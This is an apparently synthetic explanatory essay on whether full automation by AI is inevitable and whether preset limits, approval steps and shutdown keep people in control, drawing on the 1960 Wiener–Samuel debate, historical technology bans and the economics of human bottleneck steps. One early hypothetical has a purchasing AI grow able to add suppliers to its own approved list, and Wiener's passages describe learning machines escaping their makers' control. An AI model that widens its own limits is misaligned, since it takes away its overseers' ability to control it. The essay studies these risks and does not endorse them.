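# Is full automation by AI inevitable, and can limits set in advance keep humans in control?

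## The three claims and the 1960 exchange that first set them out

Automation is the use of machines to do work that people would otherwise do. Artificial intelligence (AI) has extended it from routine physical and clerical work to writing, programming, medical diagnosis and scientific research. The same person often makes three claims about where this leads. The first is that AI will eventually do all work without people. The second is that people can still keep control, because they can restrict an automated process before it runs. The third is that this arrangement is safe, because an AI system cannot improve its own abilities without help.

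The claims depend on one another. Full automation sounds alarming, and restrictions are supposed to make it tolerable. Suppose a firm gives its purchasing to an AI system with a spending cap and a list of approved suppliers. While these limits hold, nobody needs to watch each order, because the worst the system can do is spend up to the cap with suppliers the firm already trusts. But the firm chose the limits with a particular system in mind. If the system later becomes capable enough to add a supplier to the list, the restrictions no longer protect the firm. A firm that dismissed its human buyers because its rivals had done so may also loosen the cap for the same reason.

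Norbert Wiener and Arthur Samuel argued over an early version of this debate in the journal *Science* in 1960. Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. Samuel, of IBM, had written a program that learned to play checkers (draughts) better than he did. His program is simple enough to illustrate most of the terms needed for the argument.

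### Tasks, jobs and inevitability

*Full automation* is a state in which machines can and do perform every step of a job, or of all jobs, with no person needed. Automating a single task is much less than that. Samuel's program automated the choice of moves, but as he explained in his 1959 account, a person still had to enter the opponent's moves with console switches or punched cards. That person was a *necessary intermediary*, someone a process needs to get from instruction to result.

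Speeding up one task may also do little to speed up the whole process. In 1963 the program played a return match by post against Robert Nealey, a blind player from Connecticut. The program averaged about a minute per move and Nealey about three, yet the six games lasted more than five months, according to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*. The exchange of postcards was the *bottleneck*, the slowest or scarcest step, which sets the pace of a whole process. A computer ten times as fast would barely have shortened the match. Automating a job requires removing every necessary intermediary from it, and automating an economy requires doing so for every job, including new ones that appear along the way.

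The claim that full automation will happen has a strong and a weak form. *Strong inevitability* is the claim that full automation will come whatever anyone chooses, and that choices affect only when. The start-up Mechanize defended a version of it in a 2025 essay. *Weak inevitability* is the claim that full automation will come unless many actors jointly and lastingly prevent it. If many countries jointly and permanently gave up a useful technology, that would count against the strong form but not the weak one.

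A technology that nobody can refuse will not necessarily end up doing everything. In *Will the computer outwit man?*, an article for *Fortune*, Burck (1964) argued that people could no more shelve the computer than the steam engine. He was right, but he still expected the computer to go on working for people.

### Control before a run and control during it

A *preset limit* is a restriction that people fix before an automated process starts, such as a spending cap, a list of allowed actions or a time limit. Samuel's program had several preset limits. It never looked more than 20 moves ahead, and Samuel usually limited it to about 30 seconds a move. An *approval step* is a point during a run at which the process must wait for a person's consent. The program had no approval steps, so it made each move without waiting. Stopping or correcting a process during a run differs from both, because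 the process continues until somebody notices a problem and acts. Samuel could also intervene in this way, and if the learning went wrong he could manually return the program to an earlier state.

Each method has a weakness. An approval step lets people respond to what has actually happened, but the work has to wait for a person, and the step does little good if that person approves everything without question. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's output when one should question it *automation bias*. Wiener made a similar point in *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with U.S. News & World Report, where he attributed the danger of computers getting the upper hand to "essentially intellectual laziness". Shutdown works only if a warning comes early enough. Preset limits need no attention during the run, and computer scientists can sometimes prove that a program will stay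 within one, but whoever sets them has to foresee the trouble.

They also have to write it down correctly. The *specification* is the written statement of what a system must and must not do. Samuel had fixed his program's scoring with a plus sign, so that having more pieces than the opponent counted as good. He noted that with a minus sign instead, the program would play "give-away" checkers, and learning would make it better at giving its pieces away.

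These distinctions matter more for an *agent*, an AI system that uses software tools to work on a task over many steps. One instruction may set off thousands of actions before anyone looks at them.

People usually want all three methods to provide *meaningful human control*, in which people understand enough, and can act early enough, to change what a system does, and answer for it. The phrase comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace it to a 2013 report by the campaign group Article 36, after which it became a central theme of United Nations talks on such weapons. They describe it as combining understanding, intervention and traceable responsibility. They also concede that it has no universally accepted definition and is not yet part of international humanitarian law. Governments can therefore endorse the phrase while disagreeing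 about what it requires. Even so, its three parts make a useful test, because a system can pass on one and fail on another. For example, the engineer who approved a machine may be easy to identify but have had no chance to stop it.

### The ten levels

The best-known measure of how much a machine does on its own is a ten-level scale that the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up in 1978. At level 1, the person makes every decision and carries it out. At level 2 the computer offers a full set of options, at level 3 a short list, and at level 4 a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. From level 7 on, it acts without consulting the person first. It must report afterwards at level 7, reports only if asked at level 8, and reports only if it decides to at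 level 9. At level 10 it ignores the person altogether.

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects that a single line of this kind makes every gain in automation look like a loss of control. He draws two axes, one for automation and one for human control, and argues that good design can score high on both. People who use a modern camera rely on heavy automation and still think of themselves as taking the picture. A surgical robot lets a surgeon cut more precisely than an unaided hand could. Shneiderman reports that Sheridan himself was surprised at how seriously people had taken the levels.

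The objection is sound for devices whose results a user can see and redo. A photographer who dislikes a picture, for example, can take another. The objection is weaker for AI systems that do complex work in changing conditions. Shneiderman wants high automation and high human control for such tasks too, but he places them at the research frontier.

He also grants that some devices, such as airbags and pacemakers, leave no time for human control. Their makers rely on careful design, long testing and monitoring of the devices in use. This is a kind of control, and people exercise most of it before the device acts. The ten levels leave it out, since a process at level 10 could run under a very tight preset limit or under none. The airbag is the most convincing example for the second claim, because nobody wants an approval step in the middle of a crash, but it does only one thing and does not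 learn.

### Wiener on learning and speed

*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) gives two independent arguments against a popular and reassuring belief that people can always interfere with a machine they made, because nothing can come out of it that people have not put in.

The argument from learning starts with the simplest kind of game-playing machine, which scores each possible move using fixed weights for factors such as pieces gained and mobility, then plays the move with the highest score. A learning machine stops from time to time to review its past games, works out which weights would have better matched the wins and losses, and uses those from then on. The machine thus sets its own weights, using a revision rule written by the programmer. Wiener reported that checkers machines of this type could, after 10 to 20 hours, outplay the person who had programmed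 them, and that they therefore "escape from the completely effective control" of their maker. The technique also leaves the designer without a working grasp of many of the steps by which the machine reaches its conclusions. Wiener thought there would for a long time be some level at which the brain was better, but that this level might keep moving upwards.

The argument from speed applies even if the machine is not clever. Wiener granted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they can build, but he worried that they would understand it too late to act. A driver who sees a wall and brakes may still hit it, because the car covers the distance faster than the driver can react. A working brake or off switch is not enough without timely information. Wiener compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who falls over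 because he gets no signals about the position of his limbs.

The harm depends on how far a process gets before people learn that something is wrong, which may take months rather than fractions of a second. In another of Wiener's examples, an owner programs a bottle factory for maximum output and goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

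Wiener's readers had a more serious case in mind. Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, describes how missiles were replacing bombers at the time. A president who sent bombers had two or three hours before they passed the point of no return. With missiles, he had a few minutes to decide, and nobody could call them back.

Wiener concluded from this that if people cannot usefully interfere with a machine once it is running, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". This sounds much like the case for preset limits, but Wiener saw it as a burden, because people who have lost control of a running machine can rely only on what they specified in advance, and they have to get that right the first time. He imagined a machine that learned to fight from war games and might win on points at the cost of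 national survival if the scoring departed from what the country really wanted. He also doubted that machines would stay obedient as they became more capable: "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together."

### Samuel's reply

Samuel answered in *Science* on 16 September 1960, writing that a machine is not a genie and has no will. Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* quotes him as adding, "Wiener to the contrary, nothing comes out which has not been put in". The extract in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* shows that he allowed one exception, the occasional malfunction. He argued that a machine's apparent intentions are either the programmer's own, "as specified in advance", or lesser ones derived from these by rules the programmer also wrote. In his view, the machine can do nothing until someone tells it how to proceed. He wrote that anyone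 who thinks otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

The last step of Samuel's argument was weaker than he supposed, because some of his colleagues accepted the conclusion he expected people to reject. Burck reported that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, held that a person is no more and no less determinate than a computer.

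Samuel also told *Fortune* that he expected programs to instruct machines to modify their own rules, program other machines, and even design more powerful ones. But a person would first have to show them how, which would require a still deeper understanding than people had. This is an early statement of the case against *self-expansion*, in which an AI system raises its own abilities, or those of its successors, without people doing the work. Samuel admitted one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain that might act independently of its makers. He thought building one was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night.

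Samuel's confidence rested on the kind of program he wrote. In 1959 he had distinguished two approaches to machine learning. One was to start with a randomly connected network and train it by reward and punishment, which he expected to lead to general-purpose learning machines but considered far from practical. He chose the other, which was to design a highly organised program that could learn only certain specific things. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which are much closer to the first approach. In training, they acquire skills that nobody has written out as instructions, so his premise that a person must understand a skill before a machine can have it does not apply to them. Whether such systems can improve themselves remains an open question, since people may still have to design the training and supply the computers.

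### What each man got right about the program

The 1959 account shows fairly exactly what Samuel supplied and what the program worked out. Samuel supplied the rules of the game, the goal, the learning procedure and a list of 38 features of a position that might matter. The program chose which 16 features to use at a time, how much weight to give each, and whether each counted for or against a position. In one series of tests, it found after 13 or 14 games that many features had started with the wrong sign, and it corrected them. It learned to play better than Samuel in eight to ten hours of machine time. However, it could not invent new features, and Samuel knew of no satisfactory way to make it do so.

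Samuel was right, then, about where the program's aims came from. It played for piece advantage because he had told it to, and it would have played for the opposite just as consistently if he had told it to do that. Wiener was right about how it played, since it beat Samuel with weights that nobody had put in and that Samuel could not have written down beforehand. Samuel's own tests surprised him more than once. In the first series, at least 20 different features held the top weight at one time or another, and bad play by the opponent often fooled the program.

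The program won a celebrated game against Nealey in 1962, but in 1966 it lost all eight games it played against the two contestants for the world championship, four against each, according to the University of Alberta page.

Samuel's program is not evidence for or against Wiener's argument about speed, because it played at a pace Samuel could follow, he could restore an earlier version, and a mistake could lose only a game of checkers. His reply does not answer that argument either. The owner of the bottle factory can go bankrupt even if he wrote every line of its program and the factory has no will of its own. Samuel had shown that some person can always be held responsible for what a machine does, but Wiener doubted whether that person would understand enough, soon enough, to change it.

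Neither man persuaded the other. In comments he drafted on an older paper of Wiener's, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later concern an "almost paranoid obsession" and objected to blaming the computer for "man's failings". Samuel also recalled that Wiener had been calm about computers in 1952 because he believed they would always be severely limited in what they could do. Computers had since outgrown the limits Wiener assumed, which weakens the case for relying on machines staying limited.

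Wiener and Samuel hardly differed about the automatic factory. Wiener had predicted in 1949 that a factory could run with almost no employees, and Samuel thought in 1981 that such factories were coming, though slowly. They leave three questions open. The first is whether all work must be automated in the same way, which depends partly on competition. Burck expected competition to protect human judgment, because a company that let a machine make its decisions would lose to smarter rivals. That holds only while people working with machines make better decisions than machines alone. The second question is whether restrictions that people write in advance can keep a process doing what they want when it runs too fast or too far for anyone to follow. The third is whether machines still gain abilities only as people show them how, as Samuel believed, or have begun to do part of that work themselves.

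## Historical evidence: can a useful technology be refused?

Competition has often pushed societies into using technologies that many of their members would rather have done without, and people who think full automation is inevitable rely heavily on that record. Their view belongs to *technological determinism*, a family of theories in which technology shapes society far more than society shapes technology. Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, traces the modern debate to Karl Marx, who remarked that the hand-mill gives you a society with the feudal lord and the steam-mill one with the industrial capitalist. Marx was describing what machines do to a society that uses them. The claim that the machines themselves had to come, in a more or less fixed order and whatever anyone wanted, goes further.

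Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) take that step in *The future of AI is already written*. They founded Mechanize, which aims to automate the whole economy, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs there. They have a commercial interest in the conclusion, though that does not make it wrong.

They compare humanity to a stream that reaches the valley floor whatever barriers people put in its way. Their historical evidence is that inventors often make the same discovery independently, isolated societies arrive at the same techniques, and bans on useful technologies fail. They discuss nuclear power and human cloning as apparent exceptions. They then turn to economics, with the example of a robot that can clean a room with nobody in it, and conclude that people will inevitably build machines that replace workers entirely.

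### Inventions made twice

Inventors have often arrived at the same technology at about the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to make aluminium, by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through it. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain first ran their jet engines about a month apart in 1937. On 14 February 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones. The sociologist Robert Merton, whom Barnett and colleagues quote, thought that discoveries made only once were the ones that needed special explanation. By 1961 he had found 261 examples of multiple discovery, according to (Roughly) Daily (2025), and he noted that scholars had been rediscovering the pattern since at least the early nineteenth century.

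A list of examples can't show how common independent discovery is, because nobody lists the inventions that only one person made. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* collects studies that start from a whole population of ideas. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% reported that somebody had already beaten them to their current project. If they were on average halfway through, the risk per project was about 2.5%. Among proteins whose structures biologists worked out between 1999 and 2017, the figure was 2.9%. For American patents it was far lower, about 0.02%. Between 1998 and 2014, the patent office decided 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first, against some 6.3 million successful applications.

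These rates allow a rough estimate of how likely an idea is to stay undiscovered if its inventor gives up. If the chance that somebody else makes the discovery in a given year is *p*, the chance that nobody makes it in 20 years is (1 − *p*)^20. When *p* is 2 to 3%, that chance is 54 to 67%, so most such ideas would still be undiscovered after two decades. When *p* is 10%, it falls to 12%.

Clancy thinks something like the higher rate is plausible for ideas that people can see will be important, because more people are looking for them. The most popular group of proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, Lemley looks only at significant technologies and finds that almost every one was invented by multiple independent teams at nearly the same time. This supports the Mechanize argument for AI, because everyone in the field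 can see that more capable AI would be valuable, and no single researcher's resignation would delay its invention for long.

The evidence is weaker for the claim that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order. Clancy concludes that the core of knowledge is robust but the directions in which it branches are not. Research communities that lose touch with each other do come to work on different subjects. During the First World War, the share of scientists' citations going to papers from the enemy side fell by 85%, and the subjects of the two sides' papers grew less alike each year. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians built up whole fields that Americans hardly worked on. Persi Diaconis, a Harvard mathematician, had been stuck on a problem for 20 years when he asked a Soviet colleague about it and learned that mathematicians there had already studied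 it extensively.

Clancy argues in *Are Technologies Inevitable?* that policy can probably do much to change the timing, sequence and details of technologies, but that the major ones tend to turn up eventually. Some form of advanced AI may well be one of those major technologies. Barnett and colleagues go further and say that the choice between AI agents that replace workers and AI tools that assist them is a false one. To support this, they need to show that agents that need no human partner are also bound to turn up, rather than being one of several forms advanced AI could take, and simultaneous invention cannot show that.

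They also say that invention follows quickly once its prerequisites exist. By their estimate, enough computing power to train GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained the model in 2022. But other inventions took much longer. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), points out that people had been weaving for some five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle, in 1733. A determinist can answer that something else must have been missing, perhaps a large enough market for cloth. That may be true, but if the invention itself is the only evidence that its prerequisites were complete, no delay could ever disprove the rule.

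### Wheels without carts

When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had been developing separately from Europe for more than 10,000 years. Yet both societies had irrigated fields, street grids, currency, tax officials and professional armies. Barnett and colleagues infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution, and they list the wheel among the inventions that separate civilisations made independently.

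The wheel is an awkward example. In *Technocalvinism*, a direct reply to the essay, Drago notes that Mesoamericans put wheels on children's toys but made no carts, although the Maya built paved causeways, one more than 60 miles long. The usual explanation is that Mesoamericans had no animals suitable for pulling carts. Drago answers that people can push a wheelbarrow, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded goods on the animals' backs.

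His answer does not settle the matter, because porters may have been more practical than wheelbarrows over that terrain. But even then the efficient choice depended on local conditions, and societies in different conditions had no reason to make the same choice. The effect of movable type also depended on local conditions. Chinese printers had it centuries before Gutenberg, but it changed far less in China than in Europe, partly because they had to cast thousands of characters instead of a few dozen letters. Discovering a device and reorganising a society around it are separate events, sometimes centuries apart, and full automation would require that reorganisation.

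The choice of societies to compare is also a problem. In *No True Scotland*, a later essay, Maas observes that people tend to recognise a "real" civilisation by its monuments, roads and standing army. If a society must have these to count as a civilisation, it is circular to conclude that all civilisations converged on them. Cahokia, in what is now Illinois, had a complex and dominant hierarchical society without any writing. Including it makes the range of workable arrangements look wider, though it is debatable how much we can learn from a pre-modern town about industrial economies that trade and compete globally.

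### What the failed bans have in common

Barnett and colleagues give three main examples of failed control. Catholic monarchies in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries used licensing and censorship to restrain the printing press, but Protestantism spread anyway. Britain outlawed the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers carried the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition, prosecuted developers and promoted the Clipper Chip, which had a back door for the government. Within five years the policy had collapsed as encryption software spread over the internet.

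Few historians would dispute that these policies failed, but none of them was an attempt by most of the leading powers, let alone all of humanity, to do without a technology. The monarchs licensed presses and wanted them to print books they approved of. Britain used its machines heavily at home and wanted only to keep them from its competitors. The American government wanted encryption that it could read. In each case a few governments tried to control something that many other people were able and motivated to spread. The examples support weak inevitability because they are good evidence that technologies get past one country's restrictions. They are little evidence for or against the strong form, because none of them tested a joint and lasting ban.

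They also cannot give a failure rate. Historians remember a ban on printing because printing went on to change the world, so a collection of bans on famous technologies will mostly contain failures. *The Futility of Prohibition*, by Kevin Kelly on The Technium, has the same problem, although its list is much longer and includes crossbows, bathtubs, vaccines, cars and computers among the inventions that societies have banned on a wide scale. To estimate how often prohibition works, a historian would need a record of all the serious attempts, successful or not, and nobody has a complete one.

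Maas has compiled a preliminary list of about 160 candidate cases in which people delayed, held back or abandoned a technology. He thinks such cases are easy to miss because people remember a broken arms treaty more readily than a weapon that nobody built. He may well be right, but his list is biased towards finding restraint, and some of the entries are doubtful. For example, electric cars matched petrol cars in the American market in the 1900s, and Maas attributes their decline to buyers who thought petrol engines more masculine and better suited to touring. A simpler explanation, which has nothing to do with restraint, is that the batteries of the time could not match petrol for range. Maas concedes that motives are often hard to separate and that in some cases people gave up on a technology because they thought it unworkable or too expensive.

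### Nuclear power, cloning and the missing deadline

Two technologies seem to contradict the stream metaphor directly. One is nuclear power, which people had expected to be the energy of the future. American utilities cancelled many of the reactors they had on order in the 1970s and finished others. Apart from those, AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* counts no new nuclear plants between 1978 and 2023. The other technology is human cloning, which no country has developed.

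Barnett and colleagues reply that nuclear power was easy to give up because coal, oil, gas and dams could produce electricity at a similar price. They say cloning would take many decades to give anyone a competitive advantage and has been feasible for only about a generation. Both replies are reasonable. A country that cloned its best scientists would have to wait for the children to grow up, and few governments plan that far ahead.

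The replies narrow the thesis, however. The essay begins with the claim that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies regardless of what it chooses. The claim now covers only technologies that have no good substitute and that offer "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". Drago notices the change and calls the position unfalsifiable, because its defenders can say that any technology people decline must not have been decisive. That is a little harsh, since an economist could estimate the advantage before anyone knows whether people will adopt the technology, which would make the narrower claim testable.

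The claim that bans only delay a technology is harder to defend. If thirty years without cloning is weak evidence against it, a hundred years might be too, because the essay sets no period after which a continuing refusal would count against the claim. Every ban is therefore either a failure or a delay that has not ended yet. The distinction between delay and refusal also matters less in practice than the essay suggests. A delay of a year changes almost nothing, but a delay of two centuries would be a refusal for most purposes, since nobody now alive would see full automation.

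Their preferred test is the atomic bomb because, they argue, nothing else can replace it. It is worth examining alongside two other cases in which governments held back from a weapon that worked or that they believed might work.

### Three cases of restraint

Japan's refusal of firearms lasted the longest. Japanese armies used guns widely in the civil wars of the sixteenth century, but the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603, kept them scarce for about two and a half centuries. Maas calls this a ban, while the CIS's *Resistance is futile, or is it?* (2025) describes severe restrictions on production. The second description is safer, since guns never disappeared. The policy held because the country was at peace under one government that could supervise the gunsmiths, and because no foreign army was near enough to take advantage of Japan's falling behind. The arrival of American warships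 in 1853 ended that protection, and Japan rearmed within a few decades.

The second case is weather modification. From 1967 to 1972 the United States seeded clouds over Indochina to lengthen the rainy season and wash out its enemy's supply routes. In 1977 governments signed a convention against the hostile use of environmental modification. The American operation had stopped five years earlier, after newspapers exposed it, so the treaty did not end it, although Maas credits treaties with ending these programmes. The treaty probably did more to keep the practice from coming back. The signatories also gave up little, because it was never clear how much the extra rain had achieved. The case is a real example of restraint, but a weak precedent for giving up something that everyone knows is useful.

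Nuclear weapons work, but governments have abandoned most of the 31 to 38 programmes that, by Maas's count, they undertook or considered. South Africa went furthest, building six bombs before dismantling them and joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Restraint held partly because some governments could rely on an ally's weapons for protection, the treaty gave others a way to be sure their neighbours were not building bombs, and the plants that make bomb material are large, expensive and hard to hide from inspectors. Other programmes ended for domestic reasons, such as infighting or a change of regime. Restraint was only partial, since nine countries have nuclear weapons and the first to get them have kept them.

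Barnett and colleagues are therefore right that the world failed to do without nuclear weapons. But the bomb is a poor model for full automation, because nuclear weapons persist as long as one country keeps them, while full automation by definition covers every job and so requires adoption almost everywhere. Although nuclear weapons are a decisive technology, most countries capable of building them have chosen not to in the eighty years they have existed. If AI followed the same course, some countries or industries would automate completely and others would not.

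AI may be harder to refuse than the technologies that were abandoned in the past. Maas, who is sympathetic to restraint, lists conditions that helped then and are weak or absent for AI. Governments found it easier to drop a technology when its development was long and uncertain and produced nothing to sell along the way, but AI companies can sell each intermediate version. It also helped when a single institution owned the whole effort, or when the public found the technology repellent. AI also lacks many of the features that made joint bans on weapons possible.

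### When competition makes the choice

The outcomes in the Japanese and nuclear cases both depended on how dangerous it was to fall behind. A theory called *military–economic adaptationism* bases determinism on that danger, without supposing that technology has any momentum of its own. It holds that societies are free to organise and equip themselves in different ways, but those that choose less effective ways lose wars or markets to the others, and then have to copy the winners or be absorbed by them. After enough rounds the survivors resemble one another, and in hindsight their history looks like a fixed path even though people chose each step.

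On this account, determinism should hold best over long periods and large regions, where selection has time to work, and worst in the details of a single decade or firm, where custom, politics and accident have more room. It should also weaken wherever something shields people from competition, as the ocean shielded Japan under the shoguns. Keller, who accepts the label of technodeterminist, cites the Amish in *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to the Mechanize essay. The Amish still do without much modern technology, but Keller observes that in a feudal age stronger neighbours would have conquered them. They live inside a state that defends them whether or not they adopt new technology.

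The war in Ukraine shows competitive selection without such protection. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) reports that Ukraine produced about 2.2 million drones in 2024, with more than 4.5 million forecast for 2025, after years of international talks on governing such weapons had produced little. In March 2026 the country's defence ministry opened its battlefield data to partners who want to train AI for more autonomous drones. Its minister explained that Ukraine had to outperform Russia in every technological cycle. A government at risk of conquest is unlikely to refuse a weapon its enemy is using. However, countries had failed to agree on a binding limit on drones in time, so this case is not evidence that such an agreement would give way under pressure.

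How far this applies to ordinary work depends on the penalty for refusing. A country that kept human teachers while its neighbours automated theirs might have higher costs, but it would not be invaded as a result. Barnett and colleagues say that any nation refusing AI would quickly fall far behind the rest of the world. That may be true of a nation that refused AI altogether, but it does not follow for one that used AI widely and reserved some jobs for people, which is the more realistic form of refusal.

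### What can still change

Keller agrees that a society's economic base goes a long way towards determining its character, but argues that even when an outcome is inevitable, how it comes about still matters. Keller's example is the end of the British Empire. Britain was too small to rule its colonies indefinitely, but Canada and Australia gained independence gradually and peacefully, while in India partition displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. Keller argues that moving faster leaves less time to adapt, so the Mechanize founders need to justify speed itself and can't just appeal to inevitability. Keller also recognizes that delay can do harm, and thinks that unions fighting self-driving cars will lead to deaths.

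Who will own the machines is equally undecided. Someone can accept that machines will take over nearly all work and still hold that the political question is who owns them, because the same machines could support everyone or enrich a few. On that view, even if automation is inevitable, how people would live under it is still largely undecided.

Others deny that full automation is inevitable, and some of them point to the role of chance. On 26 September 1983 Soviet warning systems reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that it was a false alarm and did not report it as an attack. If he had followed the rules, nuclear war might have ended industrial civilisation and any prospect of automating it. The example refutes the claim that the future is literally fixed, but Barnett and colleagues say only that it is fixed "to a first approximation".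 And a war that prevented automation would not be a case of people refusing it. Petrov's decision shows how much can depend on one person, but not that anyone can steer a technology that thousands of companies want to sell.

Drago argues that people have done that as well. Governments subsidised solar and wind power for years, until manufacturing at scale made them cheap enough to compete with fossil fuels. He wants investors to do the same for AI that makes workers more productive, so that it becomes good enough to rival AI that replaces them. Like the founders of Mechanize, he has a commercial interest in his argument, because his company, Workshop Labs, is building AI meant to make workers more productive.

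Renewable energy is a good example, but a limited one. It succeeded because it eventually became as cheap as what it replaced, and an assisted worker may never be as cheap as a machine working alone. Drago admits that he cannot guarantee success. He is less persuasive when he says that people who truly believed their cause was inevitable would not need to recruit for it. A person can be certain that a railway will be built and still want it sooner, and the Mechanize founders say openly that they are choosing to hasten automation.

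Believing that a technology is inevitable may help to make it so. Suppose two companies would both prefer a slow, careful pace, but each would do worst by going slowly while the other raced. Each will then do whatever it expects the other to do, so persuading them that the race is unstoppable gives both a reason to race. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, find this logic in the writing of Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist who argued in 1993 that the rewards of superhuman AI would drive people to build it. They conclude that if human-level AI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

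The leaders of those competitors have encouraged the belief. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares essays that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic published within weeks of each other in 2024, and finds that both present such AI as the next stage of history and hardly mention a slower or differently governed path. Barkett acknowledges that a close reading of two essays cannot show whether readers were persuaded. Fisher and Severini's conclusion also rests on argument, not measurement, and companies would have had strong financial reasons to compete even if nobody had written about destiny. But if expectations drive even part of the competition, the outcome depends partly on what people choose to believe and say, which strong inevitability rules out.

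The two companies in the example could also escape the race if each could check that the other had slowed down. Societies have become better at this sort of coordination over the centuries and may improve further, perhaps with the help of AI that forecasts consequences or monitors agreements. But international institutions have usually taken generations to build, while AI companies release new models every few months.

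## Economic theory: when a person stops being needed

Barnett and colleagues make the economic case for full automation by comparing a cleaner who is given better tools, such as a vacuum or a robotic arm that helps pick up rubbish, with a robot that cleans a room by itself. However good the tools are, somebody has to be in the room to use them, so cleaning a thousand rooms at once takes a thousand people, whereas a thousand robots could do it without anyone. Barnett and colleagues believe this reasoning applies to virtually every job.

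A cleaning robot doesn't have to clean better than a person to replace one, because a factory can make copies of it. Once it costs less per room than a cleaner with a vacuum, a firm that uses it can undercut its rivals, which must then buy robots too or lose customers. This can happen even if no owner wants a world without cleaners. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes further pressures in the same direction. AI doesn't tire, and companies can copy it for the price of the computing. Employers must pay minimum wages and social security contributions for people, but few such costs for AI. Once people expect machines to take over a skill, they have less reason to learn it, which leaves fewer people able to compete with the machines.

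Cleaning is an easy case because anyone can see whether a room is clean and the owner gains nothing from the cleaner's presence. Most office work mixes steps a machine can do with steps that it can't do yet or that somebody wants a person to do.

### The last five hours

Suppose a process takes a person 100 hours. An AI system takes over 95 of them and does that part 100 times as fast, in 0.95 hours, while the person keeps the other 5. The process now takes 5.95 hours, and the human part makes up 84% of it. In general, if a machine takes over a fraction *a* of the work and does it *s* times as fast,

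speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *a*) + *a*/*s*).

Here the speed-up is 1/(0.05 + 0.0095), or about 16.8. Computer scientists call this formula Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much a program gains from extra processors. However fast the machine becomes, the speed-up cannot exceed 1/(1 − *a*), which is 20 here.

| Arrangement | Total hours | Speed-up | Human share of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person does everything | 100 | 1 | 100% |
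| AI does 95 hours' work, 100 times as fast | 5.95 | 16.8 | 84% |
| The same, with the AI twice as fast again | 5.48 | 18.3 | 91% |
| AI at the original speed, human part cut to 2.5 hours | 3.48 | 28.8 | 72% |
| AI does everything, 100 times as fast | 1 | 100 | 0% |

On these figures the person has become more valuable. At the start, working an hour faster would have shortened the process by 1%, and now it shortens it by 17%. The person can also complete 20 jobs in the 100 hours that one job used to take, so the firm can afford to pay much more per hour. If customers order 20 times as many jobs at the lower price, the firm needs as many human hours as before. If the increase is smaller, it needs fewer.

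With the same figures, the firm also has a stronger reason to replace the person. A rival that automates the last five hours finishes in one hour instead of 5.95, almost six times as fast. Making the AI faster gains the firm very little by comparison, so its engineers will work on automating the human part. If the person's pay has risen because the step is so important, replacing them also saves more money.

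The formula counts only time, but a firm also has to consider money. It gains by removing the person if the wages it saves, plus the value of finishing five hours sooner, exceed the cost of the mistakes that person would have caught. That may soon be true of advertising slogans, but one missed error in a bridge design can cost more than years of salary. The firm also counts only the mistakes it has to pay for, so if other people bear the cost of the rest, it will remove the person earlier than it should.

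How soon competition pushes people out also depends on whether customers want volume or speed. A firm with a backlog can hire more people to do the five-hour step in parallel, as long as it can find them. But hiring doesn't make any single job take less than five hours. People should therefore be pushed out sooner where a fast response is worth a lot, as in financial trading.

### Why scarce human steps can gain value

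Economists usually study automation with the *task model*, which treats production as a set of tasks, each done by people or machines depending on which is cheaper. Restrepo (2023) explains in *Automation* that when a machine takes over a task, it takes work away from the people who used to do it, but it also lowers costs, which tends to raise output and the demand for labour in other tasks. Wages can rise or fall, depending on which effect is larger.

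People can also move into new tasks, and they have found many in the past. Axios' *Tech industry "gripped" by sci-fi vision of AI* (2026) reports research by the MIT economist David Autor showing that six out of ten workers in 2018 had jobs that did not exist in 1940. But a new task keeps people employed only if they can do it more cheaply than a machine could.

How much the economy gains from automating some tasks depends on how well they can stand in for the others. A standard version of the model, which Gans (2025), in *Is the Dividing Line between AI Automation and Labour Clear?*, sets out, combines the amounts *y* of all the tasks *i* into total output *Y*:

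*Y* = [∫ *y*ᵢ^((σ−1)/σ) d*i*]^(σ/(σ−1)).

The number σ is the *elasticity of substitution*, which is high when more of one task easily makes up for less of another. Suppose machines multiply the output of half the tasks by 1,000, while people do the other half as before. With σ = 2, total output rises about 266-fold. With σ = 1/2, the equation reduces to the speed-up formula above, and total output does not quite double. Gans objects that such models treat AI as a single thing and leave out what it can do.

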